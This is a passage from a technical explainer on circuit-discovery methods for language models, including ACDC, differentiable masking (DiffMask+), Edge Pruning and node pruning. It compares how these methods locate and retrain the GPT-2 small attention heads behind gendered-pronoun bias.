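Mathwin and Corlouer then checked the path in the intact model. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 did attend to the name, and 9.7 and 10.9 to "is". Patching along parts of the path gave further support.

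MLPs play a much larger role here than in the indirect-object circuit. Chintam and colleagues compare only attention heads, which leaves out what the MLPs do to the information between heads.

The isolated circuit performed about 65% as well as the full model while using 5% of its head-position pairs. One of the hackathon's judges thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was, because most words in the sentence have no bearing on the pronoun and leaving them out would shrink any circuit.

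The same judge questioned the counterfactual. Replacing "Dave" with "That person" removes the name as well as the gender, so some of the circuit may detect that there is a name to look up and have nothing to do with gender. Replacing "Dave" with a name of the opposite gender would have controlled for this, much as replacing "nurse" with "man" does.

The task also measures something different from the nurse prompts, because "he" is the expected pronoun for Dave, while "she" for a nurse is a stereotype. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) criticise mechanistic studies of gender for concentrating on one narrow task, such as pronoun prediction, or for not separating factual gender from bias. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 might contribute to both factual gender and bias, but the Dave prompts alone cannot establish that.

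### How the settings change the circuit

No rule determines the right threshold. Thresholds for different measures are not comparable, since 0.05 of KL divergence is a different quantity from 0.05 of probability or logit difference.

Conmy and colleagues' clearest figures are for a smaller model, a four-layer transformer without MLPs. Its task is to complete the documentation of a Python function with the right variable name. A positive logit difference means the model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong ones.

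| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Same, with zeros as replacements | 177 | 3.35 | −2.9 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one that researchers had drawn by hand, but on average both circuits score a wrong name higher than the correct one. ACDC needed more edges to get a circuit that does the task, and many of those edges are not in the hand-drawn version. A circuit's resemblance to a published one is therefore weak evidence that it reproduces the behaviour.

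The replacement values matter as well. At the same threshold, using zeros instead of counterfactual values gave a larger circuit that performed far worse.

The order of testing can also change the result, because ACDC tests each edge only once. If two edges are interchangeable, the order determines which one is kept. By default, ACDC starts with a component's incoming edges from later layers and works back to those from earlier layers. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of heads within a layer also mattered on a task involving repeated sequences of words.

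Bayat Makou and colleagues examined how often this kind of arbitrary choice occurs. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that requires copying a repeated sequence. Repeated runs under the same conditions kept different edges, but the resulting circuits did the same job. They conclude that ACDC picks one of many equally good circuits, and suggest running it several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

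This makes it harder to compare methods by overlap. If two runs of the same method can select different edges but still identify the same computation, a low Jaccard index between two methods doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong. The problem is probably milder for lists of heads, since two different edges can involve the same head.

Finally, the researcher has to choose how finely to divide the model. GPT-2 small has about 11,600 edges if each attention head has a single input, and 32,923 if the query, key and value inputs are separate. The nine-head circuit for indirect objects came from the coarser graph and the 443-edge circuit from the finer one, so the two differ in how the model was divided as well as in threshold.

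A finer graph can reveal things that a coarser one hides. Mathwin and Corlouer found the role of MLP 7 at "is" only because they had separated the positions. In the Python model, one head does two jobs at two positions, and ACDC could not distinguish them because the graph treated the head as one unit. Testing whole paths from input to output instead of single edges would go further, but GPT-2 small has more than 10¹⁴ such paths.

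### Components that work against the task

Some components lower a model's score on the task. In the indirect-object task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the right name and then reduce its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident, which reduces the training penalty when it is wrong. An explanation of the model's output must include these heads, because without them the model would predict the right name more strongly.

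When ACDC optimises logit difference, it cannot keep such components. Since the algorithm looks for rises in a quantity that should stay low, one uses the negative of the logit difference, F, and deletes an edge if:

$$F(H_{new})-F(H)<\tau$$

Suppose the current logit difference is 3.5 and τ is 0.1. Cutting an edge from a helpful head lowers the logit difference to 3.0, so F rises by 0.5 and ACDC keeps the edge. Cutting an edge from head 10.7 raises the logit difference to 4.2, so F falls by 0.7. Because this change in F is negative, ACDC deletes the edge for any positive τ.

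After many such deletions, the circuit can favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. Conmy and colleagues found indirect-object circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Mathwin and Corlouer also found a pronoun circuit that outperformed GPT-2 small. Such a circuit scores very well but gives a misleading picture of the model.

KL divergence reduces the problem because a circuit scores worse if it is either too confident or not confident enough. Conmy and colleagues recommend it mainly for this reason, but also because it needs no list of right and wrong answers.

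Even so, ACDC kept the negative name movers only at very low thresholds. One likely reason is that cutting them changes the predictions by less than τ. Another is that earlier deletions can hide their effect. If pruning has already lowered the probability of the right name from 50% to 40%, cutting an edge from a negative head might bring it back to 45%. The divergence then falls, so ACDC deletes the edge.

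Conmy and colleagues tried two other rules. The first deletes an edge if this brings the circuit's logit difference closer to the model's, or moves it away by less than τ. This proved unstable because, once the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, deleting a helpful component counts as an improvement, so ACDC removes components it would otherwise have kept. In one run of an early version, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the model.

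The second rule keeps any edge whose removal changes the logit difference by at least τ in either direction. This should in principle retain the negative heads, but on the indirect-object task the rule recovered the known circuit less well than plain logit difference and much less well than KL divergence.

For gender bias, ACDC risks deleting components that counteract the stereotype. Such components probably exist, because Vig and colleagues found many heads in GPT-2 small that lower the joint effect on WinoBias. If ACDC optimises the gap between "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that", it will tend to delete these components, and the resulting circuit may be more biased than GPT-2.

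## Differentiable masking and DiffMask+

ACDC decides on one edge at a time and greedy selection picks one head at a time, and neither revisits a decision. Both methods can therefore miss the set of ten heads that together shift GPT-2 small's pronouns the most. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so differentiable masking uses gradient descent to find an approximate solution, adjusting the masks on all the heads together.

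### Turning the search into optimisation

Give each head a mask value m between 0 and 1, and replace its output h with a mixture of h and its output h̃ on the counterfactual prompt:

$$h'=(1-m)\,h+m\,\tilde h$$

When m is 0, the head keeps its value from "The nurse said that". When m is 1, it takes its value from "The man said that", as in ordinary activation patching. When m is 0.3, a number that is 2 in the first run and −1 in the second becomes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1.

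The pronoun probabilities now change smoothly with m. One backward pass gives their derivatives with respect to all 144 mask values, which show whether swapping slightly more of each head would make "he" more likely. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves every value a little in the direction that makes "he" more likely.

On its own, this doesn't select anything, because the optimiser can swap part of every head. The penalty should depend on how many heads have a nonzero mask value, known as the L₀ norm, rather than on the sum of the mask values, since 100 heads at 0.1 give the same sum as ten heads at 1. But the L₀ norm changes only when a mask value reaches or leaves zero, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction.

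### Hard concrete masks

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) solved this problem in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* to make networks smaller. Their method draws each mask value at random from a distribution called the hard concrete, and learns the distribution instead of the value. In one test they cut the layers of a digit classifier from 784, 300 and 100 units to 266, 88 and 33, with an error rate of 1.8%.

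Write ℓ for the location, which is the number that training adjusts, and T for a fixed temperature. A draw starts with a random number u between 0 and 1:

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u-\ln(1-u)+\ell}{T}\right)\qquad \bar s=1.2\,s-0.1\qquad m=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s))$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The second step stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the third clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1. With ℓ at 0 and T at 2/3, the value that Louizos and colleagues used, five draws come out like this:

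| u | s | Stretched | Mask value m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1 |

Stretching and clipping the sigmoid's output lets draws reach exactly 0 or 1, which a sigmoid alone never does. At this value of ℓ, 17% of draws are exactly 0 and another 17% are exactly 1. Raising ℓ to 3 makes 80% of draws exactly 1, and lowering it to −3 makes 80% exactly 0.

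Gradients can still reach ℓ because all the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on ℓ. For a given u, the mask value is a differentiable function of ℓ. Its derivative is zero when the draw is clipped, as in the first and last rows, but nonzero when the draw lands in between. The average mask value over many draws changes smoothly with ℓ.

### Limiting the number of swaps

The distribution also solves the counting problem. The number of non-zero masks in a single draw has no useful derivative, but the probability that a mask is non-zero does:

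$$P(m\neq 0)=\sigma(\ell+T\ln 11)$$

The 11 comes from the stretched range, 1.1 divided by 0.1. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of swapped heads. With every location at 0, each head has a 0.83 probability of being swapped, so the expected number for GPT-2 small is about 120.

To bring that number down to a target α, one could add it to the loss with a fixed weight, but finding the weight that yields ten heads would take trial and error. A Lagrange multiplier λ adjusts the weight during training:

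$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\ell}\;\Big[\text{task loss}+\lambda\Big(\sum_i P(m_i\neq 0)-\alpha\Big)\Big]$$

Training updates the locations by gradient descent on this expression and λ by gradient ascent. λ grows while the expected count exceeds α, which raises the penalty for each swap, and shrinks once the count drops below α. A head stays selected only if swapping it lowers the task loss by more than the current penalty per swap.

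### Flipping pronouns in an LSTM

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads a sentence word by word and carries information forward in its hidden units. The LSTM had 1,300 units in two layers, so checking every set of four units would take over 10¹¹ evaluations.

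They tried two tasks. In one, the intervention had to change the number of a verb, so that after "doctors" the model would prefer "admires" to "admire". In the other, which used Vig and colleagues' profession prompts, it had to flip the pronoun. The task loss was the probability of the word the model originally preferred, divided by the probability of the alternative. An intervention succeeded if this ratio fell below 1.

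Instead of taking replacement values from a counterfactual sentence, De Cao and colleagues learned them along with the mask. They also added a KL divergence term to keep the model's other predictions as they were. The averages over three runs were:

| Task | Where they changed units | Units changed | Predictions flipped | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | at the subject | 5.0 | 88.8% | 0.032 |
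| Verb number | at every word | 3.3 | 99.3% | 0.075 |
| Pronoun | at the profession | 5.7 | 95.8% | 0.009 |
| Pronoun | at every word | 3.3 | 100% | 0.075 |

Changing about five of the 1,300 units at a single word was usually enough to flip the model's prediction. Changing units at every word flipped more predictions with fewer units, but disturbed the rest of the model's output more.

The main alternative for training a yes-or-no mask is REINFORCE, which draws random masks and makes the ones that score well more likely, but its gradient estimates are noisy. With the same sparsity target for both methods, the hard concrete mask took half an hour, used 4.3 units and flipped 92.3% of predictions. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours, used 6.0 units and flipped 87.6%. With a looser target, REINFORCE flipped every prediction but needed 20 units and 5.2 hours.

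Masking can also find units that one-at-a-time tests miss. Earlier researchers had switched off units in this LSTM one by one and found two that control verb number. The mask selected one of these in all 25 runs and the other in 44% of them. In every run, it also selected two units that the earlier search had not found.

The method's choice of units is only partly stable. In ten runs on the pronoun task, three units appeared every time, while seven others appeared in 10% to 60% of runs. Evidently, several different sets of units can work, as with the circuits that ACDC finds.

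When the optimiser changed only the profession word to produce "he", it learned replacement values of 1.00 or −1.00 for every selected unit, which are the limits of an LSTM hidden unit's output. Units may rarely or never reach these values on real sentences. The experiment therefore shows that these few units can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in normal use.

### The changes that make DiffMask+

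Chintam and colleagues combined differentiable masking with the activation swaps of causal mediation analysis and named the result DiffMask+. They describe two changes.

DiffMask+ learns one mask for the whole dataset. The original DiffMask, from 2020, used an extra model to produce a mask distribution for each input, which can explain a single prediction but does not give one list of heads. Chintam and colleagues needed one list because they planned to retrain the selected heads to reduce the bias. De Cao and colleagues had already trained a shared mask for their LSTM.

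The other, more important change is that DiffMask+ takes its replacement values from the counterfactual sentence instead of learning them. Training then determines only which heads to swap, and can't push a head's output to an extreme value to get the desired result. A fully swapped head always has an output that the model produces on "The man said that". Mediation analysis and ACDC use the same kind of replacement, which makes the three methods easier to compare.

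### The loss, term by term

Write p for the model's normal output distribution and p̃ for its distribution with the mask applied. DiffMask+ solves:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\min_{\ell}\,\sum_x \frac{\tilde p(\text{stereotypical}\mid x)}{\tilde p(\text{anti-stereotypical}\mid x)}+\lambda\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{144}P(m_i\neq 0)-\alpha\Big)+\beta\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)$$

Chintam and colleagues masked all 144 attention heads at the last position of the prompt. They set α to 10, to select ten heads, and β, the weight of the KL term, to 1. They trained for 200 passes through the dataset with a learning rate of 0.001, and every mask started with a location of 0.5.

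The ratio pushes the mask towards heads that carry the profession's gender to the end of the prompt. In Vig and colleagues' nurse example, "she" is initially 7.2 times as likely as "he". If the mask reproduced the full counterfactual run, this ratio would fall to 0.08.

Mediation analysis uses the inverse of the DiffMask+ ratio. Once a prompt has flipped, the DiffMask+ ratio is below 1, so further swaps can lower the loss by less than 1, however far they push the model towards "he". The DiffMask+ loss therefore depends most on prompts where the stereotype is still strong. The ratio in mediation analysis has no upper limit, so a few prompts with extreme flips can dominate the average indirect effect.

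DiffMask+ is likely to leave out heads that work against the stereotype. If swapping a head makes "she" more likely after "The nurse said that", the ratio rises, so the optimisation favours leaving that head unswapped. ACDC also tends to miss such heads when it optimises the probability difference.

The sparsity term discourages selecting redundant heads. If two heads carry the same information, also swapping the second adds to the count without lowering the ratio, so the optimiser should drop it, as greedy selection would.

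Differentiable masking should also find pairs of heads that matter only in combination more easily than greedy selection does. With a starting location of 0.5, most masks are non-zero in any given draw, so most heads are at least partly swapped when training begins. Both heads in such a pair are then often swapped together, and the gradient can reflect their joint effect. It can also reflect the effect of backup heads, which can't take over if the mask has swapped them too. This isn't guaranteed, because gradient descent may settle on a set that is good but not the best.

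The KL term penalises heads that change the rest of the prediction. "Nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender, and a head that carries the profession might alter the probabilities of many words besides pronouns. The penalty for swapping it is larger than for swapping a head that carries only gender.

This term also conflicts with lowering the ratio. The LSTM version averages KL divergence over every word in the sentence, so most of it concerns predictions other than the pronoun. DiffMask+ changes heads only at the last position, so it can affect only the distribution that contains the pronouns, and reversing which pronoun is more likely increases the KL divergence. The conflict is mild in the nurse example, because reproducing the counterfactual run lowers the ratio by 7.1 and adds only about 0.5 of KL divergence. But for a profession where the stereotypical pronoun is only 1.2 times as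 likely, the ratio can fall by at most 1.2, so the KL term has much more influence.

Chintam and colleagues ran mediation analysis and ACDC without a term like this. They suggest this difference may explain why four of the ten heads that DiffMask+ selected were on neither of the other methods' lists.

### What rounding can lose

A trained mask gives each head a distribution over mask values, which must be converted into a yes-or-no decision to produce a list of heads. Chintam and colleagues describe a rule that swaps a head if its expected mask value is at least 0.5, but for their final list they took the ten heads with the highest expected values.

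The two rules agree only if exactly ten heads end up above 0.5. If seven do, the list includes three heads that the mask leaves mostly unchanged. If 14 do, the list omits four heads that are above 0.5. In either case, the tenth and eleventh heads may have nearly equal values.

Rounding can also separate heads that only work together. Suppose heads D and E flip the pronoun only when both are swapped, and training ends with expected mask values of 0.55 for D and 0.45 for E. The soft mask partially swaps both heads and produces part of the effect. Rounding at 0.5 swaps D fully and E not at all, so the effect disappears.

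A partial swap that leaves a head half "nurse" and half "man" may put it in a state that no sentence produces. Because the later layers are nonlinear, their response to two half-swapped heads is weak evidence of how they would respond to one fully swapped head.

To keep the gap small, De Cao and colleagues added a second constraint, on the expected number of masks strictly between 0 and 1. The DiffMask+ loss has no such term. Fully swapping the ten chosen heads and measuring the pronoun probabilities again would test for the gap directly.

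### Putting the masks on edges

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on connections instead of components. DiffMask+ searches for a few heads whose replacement flips the prediction, while Edge Pruning trains directly for faithfulness by searching for a few edges that preserve the prediction when every other edge carries its counterfactual value.

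Write y for a component's output on the real prompt and ỹ for its output on the counterfactual one. Component i then receives:

$$\sum_{j}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big)$$

The sum runs over the token vector and all earlier components. The mask z uses the opposite convention to m. An edge stays in the circuit when z = 1 and carries the counterfactual value when z = 0.

When edges are masked, the components no longer share one residual stream. Each receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store every earlier output separately, which takes much more memory.

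Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to remove enough edges by training edge masks alone, so they gave each component a second mask that cuts all its outgoing edges at once. The loss combines the KL divergence from the full model with a Lagrangian penalty, whose sparsity target rises over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Runs tend to settle slightly below the target, so the researchers sometimes set it above 100%. After training, they search for the rounding threshold that keeps the circuit as sparse as the soft mask, usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

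*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* compares Edge Pruning with ACDC and with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once. The main test was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with 30 sentence templates instead of one. Each method ran on a single H100 GPU and had to remove 96.6% of the edges. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model and the running time.

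| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92, 5.2 hours | 0.88, 11.3 hours | too slow to run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47, 21 seconds | 3.66, 43 seconds | 3.78, 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25, 46 minutes | 0.22, 49 minutes | 0.20, 51 minutes |

Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this sparsity only Edge Pruning did better than guessing. Its running time hardly grows with the size of the dataset because it always takes the same number of training steps, each on 32 prompts.

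Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit on this task with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the exact circuits of two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs.

The advantage was much smaller on Mathwin and Corlouer's gendered-pronoun task, where Edge Pruning was about as faithful as the other methods when circuits kept many edges and slightly better when they kept few. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges separately, or estimating their effects from gradients, works well enough when a task has a single template or only two possible answers. The nurse prompts also have two answers and come from simple templates, so learning all the masks together may help little there.

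They also trained 12 masks per task from different random starting points. The circuits were almost equally sparse and faithful, but two circuits for the same task typically had a Jaccard index of only 0.5 to 0.7. Since Edge Pruning's circuits differ this much between runs, circuits from two different methods can hardly be expected to overlap more.

### A model with 13 billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.87 million edges that is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False and False) or True". They trained one mask on prompts with an instruction and another on prompts with three solved examples.

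The instruction circuit kept 1,041 edges and got 79.25% of answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit for solved examples kept 1,464 edges and got 87.25% right, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100s.

The circuits share 653 edges, while two random sets of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. Each circuit also works fairly well on the other kind of prompt. For example, the circuit for solved examples scored 75.75% when given instructions. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

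The Jaccard index of the two circuits is 0.35, well below the 0.5 to 0.7 for repeated runs in GPT-2. The prompts and the random starting points could both contribute to the difference, and separating their effects would require a second run on the same prompts.

A circuit of 1,000 edges is also hard to interpret. The researchers managed to describe only a small part of it, a pair of heads that seem to evaluate expressions such as "a and b". One head attends from the operator back to a, and the other attends from b back to the operator.

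### From whole layers to single neurons

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) returned to masking components, but at several scales. Whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons each get a hard concrete mask, and one training run learns all the masks. If a block's mask ends up closed, everything inside the block is removed too.

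The loss is the sum of the KL divergence from the full model, a penalty when the right answer does not score higher than the wrong one by a set margin, and the expected number of open masks. This last term has a fixed weight, chosen between 0.7 and 0.95, instead of a Lagrange multiplier.

The method needs far less memory than Edge Pruning because it doesn't have to store every component's output separately. On GPT-2 small it took 350 seconds and 6.3 GB, while Edge Pruning took 2,756 seconds and 33 GB. The method also ran on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU, where it removed more than 90% of the attention heads on both tasks that Haider and colleagues tried.

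| Task (GPT-2 small) | Heads kept, of 144 | MLPs kept, of 12 | KL, node pruning | KL, Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 34 | 6 | 0.466 | 0.169 |
| Gendered pronouns | 32 | 3 | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| Greater-Than | 9 | 6 | 0.048 | 0.044 |

Edge Pruning kept all 12 MLPs on every task. The node-pruned circuits keep far fewer MLPs and give the right answer about as often, but on two of the three tasks their predictions are considerably further from the full model's. On the pronoun task the circuit was right 98.4% of the time, which shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of faithfulness when there are only two answers.

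Node pruning kept MLPs 0, 3 and 7 in the pronoun circuit. All three are on the path that ACDC found for the same task, but node pruning removed MLPs 10 and 11, which had the largest direct effects there. Removing them might explain some of the divergence from the full model. The choice of counterfactual could matter too, since the ACDC run removed the whole name.

The rounding rule here is looser than DiffMask+'s. It keeps a component if its mask is non-zero in more than half of draws, however small the value. With a location of −1.5, a typical draw lets through about 1% of the component's real signal, yet the final circuit includes the component in full.

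Node pruning doesn't show which of the surviving components read from each other. Haider and colleagues showed that one can prune edges afterwards, when few edges are left. On the pronoun task, this raised the share of removed edges from 95.2% to 98.8%.

### Noise in place of a counterfactual

All these transformer methods need a counterfactual for every prompt. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, do without one during training by mixing each component's output with random noise:

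$$h'=w\,h+(1-w)\,\varepsilon$$

The noise ε has the same mean and variance as the component's outputs across a batch of prompts, and w is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The loss is based on the information bottleneck, an idea from information theory. One term keeps the noisy model's predictions close to the original model's, and the other limits how much information about the original activations gets through. Components needed for the task end up with little noise.

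The weights come from a plain sigmoid, so they never reach exactly 0 or 1. To get a circuit, Bian and colleagues rank the components by weight and keep as many as they want. In an ablation on Greater-Than, noise worked better than hard concrete masks for circuits large enough to preserve the model's predictions. With fewer than about 45 heads, every version's predictions were very different from the full model's.

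On the indirect-object task, IBCircuit's circuits with few heads kept a higher logit difference than those from ACDC, attribution patching and subnetwork probing, an earlier masking method. On Greater-Than, it matched ACDC with more than 70 heads but did worse with fewer. When it selected edges instead of heads, it beat ACDC and edge attribution patching on both tasks. It also scaled to GPT-2 XL, where its circuits had a higher logit difference than those from edge attribution patching when both kept about 1% to 3% of the model's 2.2 million edges.

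Doing without counterfactuals saves work, but researchers can no longer choose which difference between prompts the method traces. For example, noise based on a batch of profession prompts would obscure everything that varies across the batch, including the verb, so heads that carry the verb could rank highly if they affect the next word at all. To test the finished circuits, Bian and colleagues went back to patching in activations from corrupted prompts.

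## All three methods on the same prompts

Chintam and colleagues ran mediation analysis, ACDC and DiffMask+ on GPT-2 small with the same prompts. They then retrained the heads each method had selected, to see whether this would make the model less biased.

The prompts come from a larger version of the Professions dataset, with 17 templates and 299 professions, which makes 5,083 sentences. The counterfactuals again replace the profession with "man" or "woman", and all the swaps happen at the last position.

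For mediation analysis, they used top-k selection instead of the slower greedy version, and stopped at ten heads because the indirect effects fall off quickly after that. They also took ten heads from DiffMask+. From ACDC they took every head in the circuit that remained after pruning at a threshold of 0.01 in probability. In the nurse example, the probability of "she" is 0.193 higher than that of "he", so an edge would have to account for about 5% of that difference to stay in the circuit. The ACDC circuit also contains MLPs and embeddings, which the comparison of heads leaves out.

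### Five heads in common

Five heads are on all three lists. DiffMask+ selected five others, only one of which is on another list. Mediation analysis and ACDC agree more closely with each other than either does with DiffMask+. Most of the selected heads are in the last four layers.

To see how much of this could be luck, suppose that each method picked ten of the 144 heads at random. The expected number of heads on all three lists would be:

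$$144\times\left(\frac{10}{144}\right)^3\approx 0.05$$

If the methods picked at random from only the 48 heads in the last four layers, all three lists would share an average of 0.43 heads, and they would share five or more less than once in 100,000 tries.

But any reasonable method should beat random picking, because probably only a few heads carry information about the profession to the end of the prompt, and the method would choose among those. If each method picked ten heads at random from the same 14, all three would share 5.1 on average. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the methods narrow the search to a similar small group of heads, but weak evidence that they agree on which of those heads matter most.

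The pairwise overlap is also modest. DiffMask+ shares five or six heads with mediation analysis, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33 or 0.43. Repeated runs of Edge Pruning scored 0.5 to 0.7 against each other, although that comparison used edges, which are harder to match than heads.

### Why the agreement proves less than it seems to

All three methods use the same model, dataset, counterfactuals and position in the prompt. If one of these choices distorts the results, it probably distorts them for all three methods, and their lists of components would still agree.

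The counterfactuals, for example, remove the profession along with its gender. If a head passes on to later layers the fact that the subject has a job, and this happens to affect the pronoun, all three methods could select it.

The choice of position may also be part of the reason the selected heads are so late. In Mathwin and Corlouer's pronoun circuit, information about the name reaches the end of the prompt through "is". If a head in the nurse prompt moved gender from "nurse" to "said" in the same way, any method that swaps only at "that" would miss it.

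Chintam and colleagues give a different but compatible explanation. They suggest that the early MLPs add information to the profession's position, and later heads then move the result to the end of the prompt. Earlier work on how models recall facts found the same order.

They also don't report repeat runs of the search. This matters little for mediation analysis, which gives the same list every time on the same data, or for ACDC if the order of the edges is fixed. But DiffMask+ trains on random draws of the mask, so a second run could produce a different list, as happened with De Cao and colleagues' LSTM.

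### The four heads that only DiffMask+ selected

Chintam and colleagues suspect that the cause is the KL term, which only DiffMask+ has. This is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. DiffMask+ may drop a duplicate head that top-k selection would keep, which frees a place for another head. The result could also be due to chance, since the list comes from a single training run.

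These explanations would be fairly easy to tell apart. If the KL term is responsible, setting its weight to zero should make the four heads disappear. If redundancy is responsible, greedy selection should find some of them. If it is chance, they should appear in some runs but not others.

### Retraining the selected heads

If the selected heads cause the bias, retraining them should reduce it more than retraining other heads. Chintam and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small on BUG, a collection of natural sentences with gendered pronouns. They used a balanced version with 25,844 sentences and equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In each condition they updated only one part of the model, and they repeated the training with five random seeds.

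They measured bias as the share of sentence pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical version a higher probability, so an unbiased model would score 0.5. They used three sets of pairs:

- CrowS-Pairs, in its gender section, covers stereotypes about men and women in general, including many that have nothing to do with jobs.
- WinoBias is limited here to sentences in which the grammar settles whom the pronoun refers to.
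- Professions is the dataset they had used to find the heads.

To check for damage, the study measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 24 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely ones. The study also used BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity | BLiMP |
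|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2 small) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.69 | 0.80 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.16 | 0.77 |
| All attention layers | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 28.22 | 0.78 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.67 | 0.77 |
| Whole ACDC circuit, with MLPs | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 32.89 | 0.76 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.72 | 0.77 |
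| Mediation heads | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.62 | 0.77 |
| ACDC heads | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.62 | 0.77 |
| DiffMask+ heads | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.84 | 0.78 |

The CrowS-Pairs column is the best evidence that the methods found heads that matter. Only the selected heads lower the score, and the DiffMask+ heads move it about a third of the way to 0.5. Since CrowS-Pairs looks nothing like "The nurse said that", this also suggests that the heads matter beyond the prompts used to find them.

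On WinoBias, by contrast, retraining the last four attention layers or the whole model works best, and even the random heads do slightly better than the selected ones. Chintam and colleagues suggest that some datasets test explicit gender bias and others implicit bias, and that the model may represent the two in different components.

On the Professions prompts, every version of the model still prefers the stereotypical pronoun at least 81% of the time. This is a little surprising, because swapping the selected heads has the most effect on these prompts. But swapping replaces a head's output with one chosen to reverse the pronoun, while fine-tuning on BUG trains the head to predict ordinary text, so a head can be a good place to intervene even if this training doesn't change it much.

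Retraining a few heads raises perplexity far less than retraining the whole model. The methods' choice of heads explains none of this difference, since retraining ten random heads raises perplexity by the same amount. The number of parameters doesn't fully explain it either, because retraining all 48 heads in the last four attention layers raises perplexity less than retraining any of the sets of ten.

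Retraining the selected heads has a clearer advantage in grammar. BLiMP includes a test of gender agreement, which checks, for example, whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary hurt herself" than to "Mary hurt himself". Retraining the last four layers lowered accuracy on this test by 1.2%. Retraining the selected heads had no significant effect, so the drop on CrowS-Pairs did not come from the model losing information about which words are female.

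The comparison with random heads doesn't control for depth, because the selected heads are mostly late and the random ones come from the whole model. Ten unselected heads from the last four layers would have been a better comparison. Retraining those layers in full left the CrowS-Pairs score at 0.58, which suggests that depth alone isn't enough, but that condition also changes many more parameters.

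### Two identical rows

The rows for the mediation heads and the ACDC heads are identical on every measure, including perplexity to two decimal places. The two methods probably selected the same ten heads, so training with the same seeds produced the same models.

The lists from causal mediation analysis and automated circuit discovery cannot be identical. If they were, any head that DiffMask+ shared with one would also be on the other. Four of the ten DiffMask+ heads are on neither list, so the other six would have to be on all three, but Chintam and colleagues report only five such heads.

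Two different sets of heads are very unlikely to give identical averages on seven measures. Perhaps the researchers fine-tuned the same set twice, or copied one row by mistake. They say only that the two methods perform similarly. Until someone reruns the experiment, it is safer to count the two rows as one result, which leaves two tests of the selected heads instead of three.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

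The fine-tuning experiment relies on the assumption that the best place to change a behaviour is the place that causes it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on factual knowledge and found that it did not hold.

Researchers used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, can recall. It adds random noise to the token vectors of the subject, such as "Autonomous University of Madrid", until the model no longer predicts that the university is in Spain. It then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability of "Spain" returns. If most of it returns, those layers carry the fact.

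Next they edited each fact with ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as "Sweden". They did this separately at nine different layers. The rewrite score measures how far the edit raised the probability p of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

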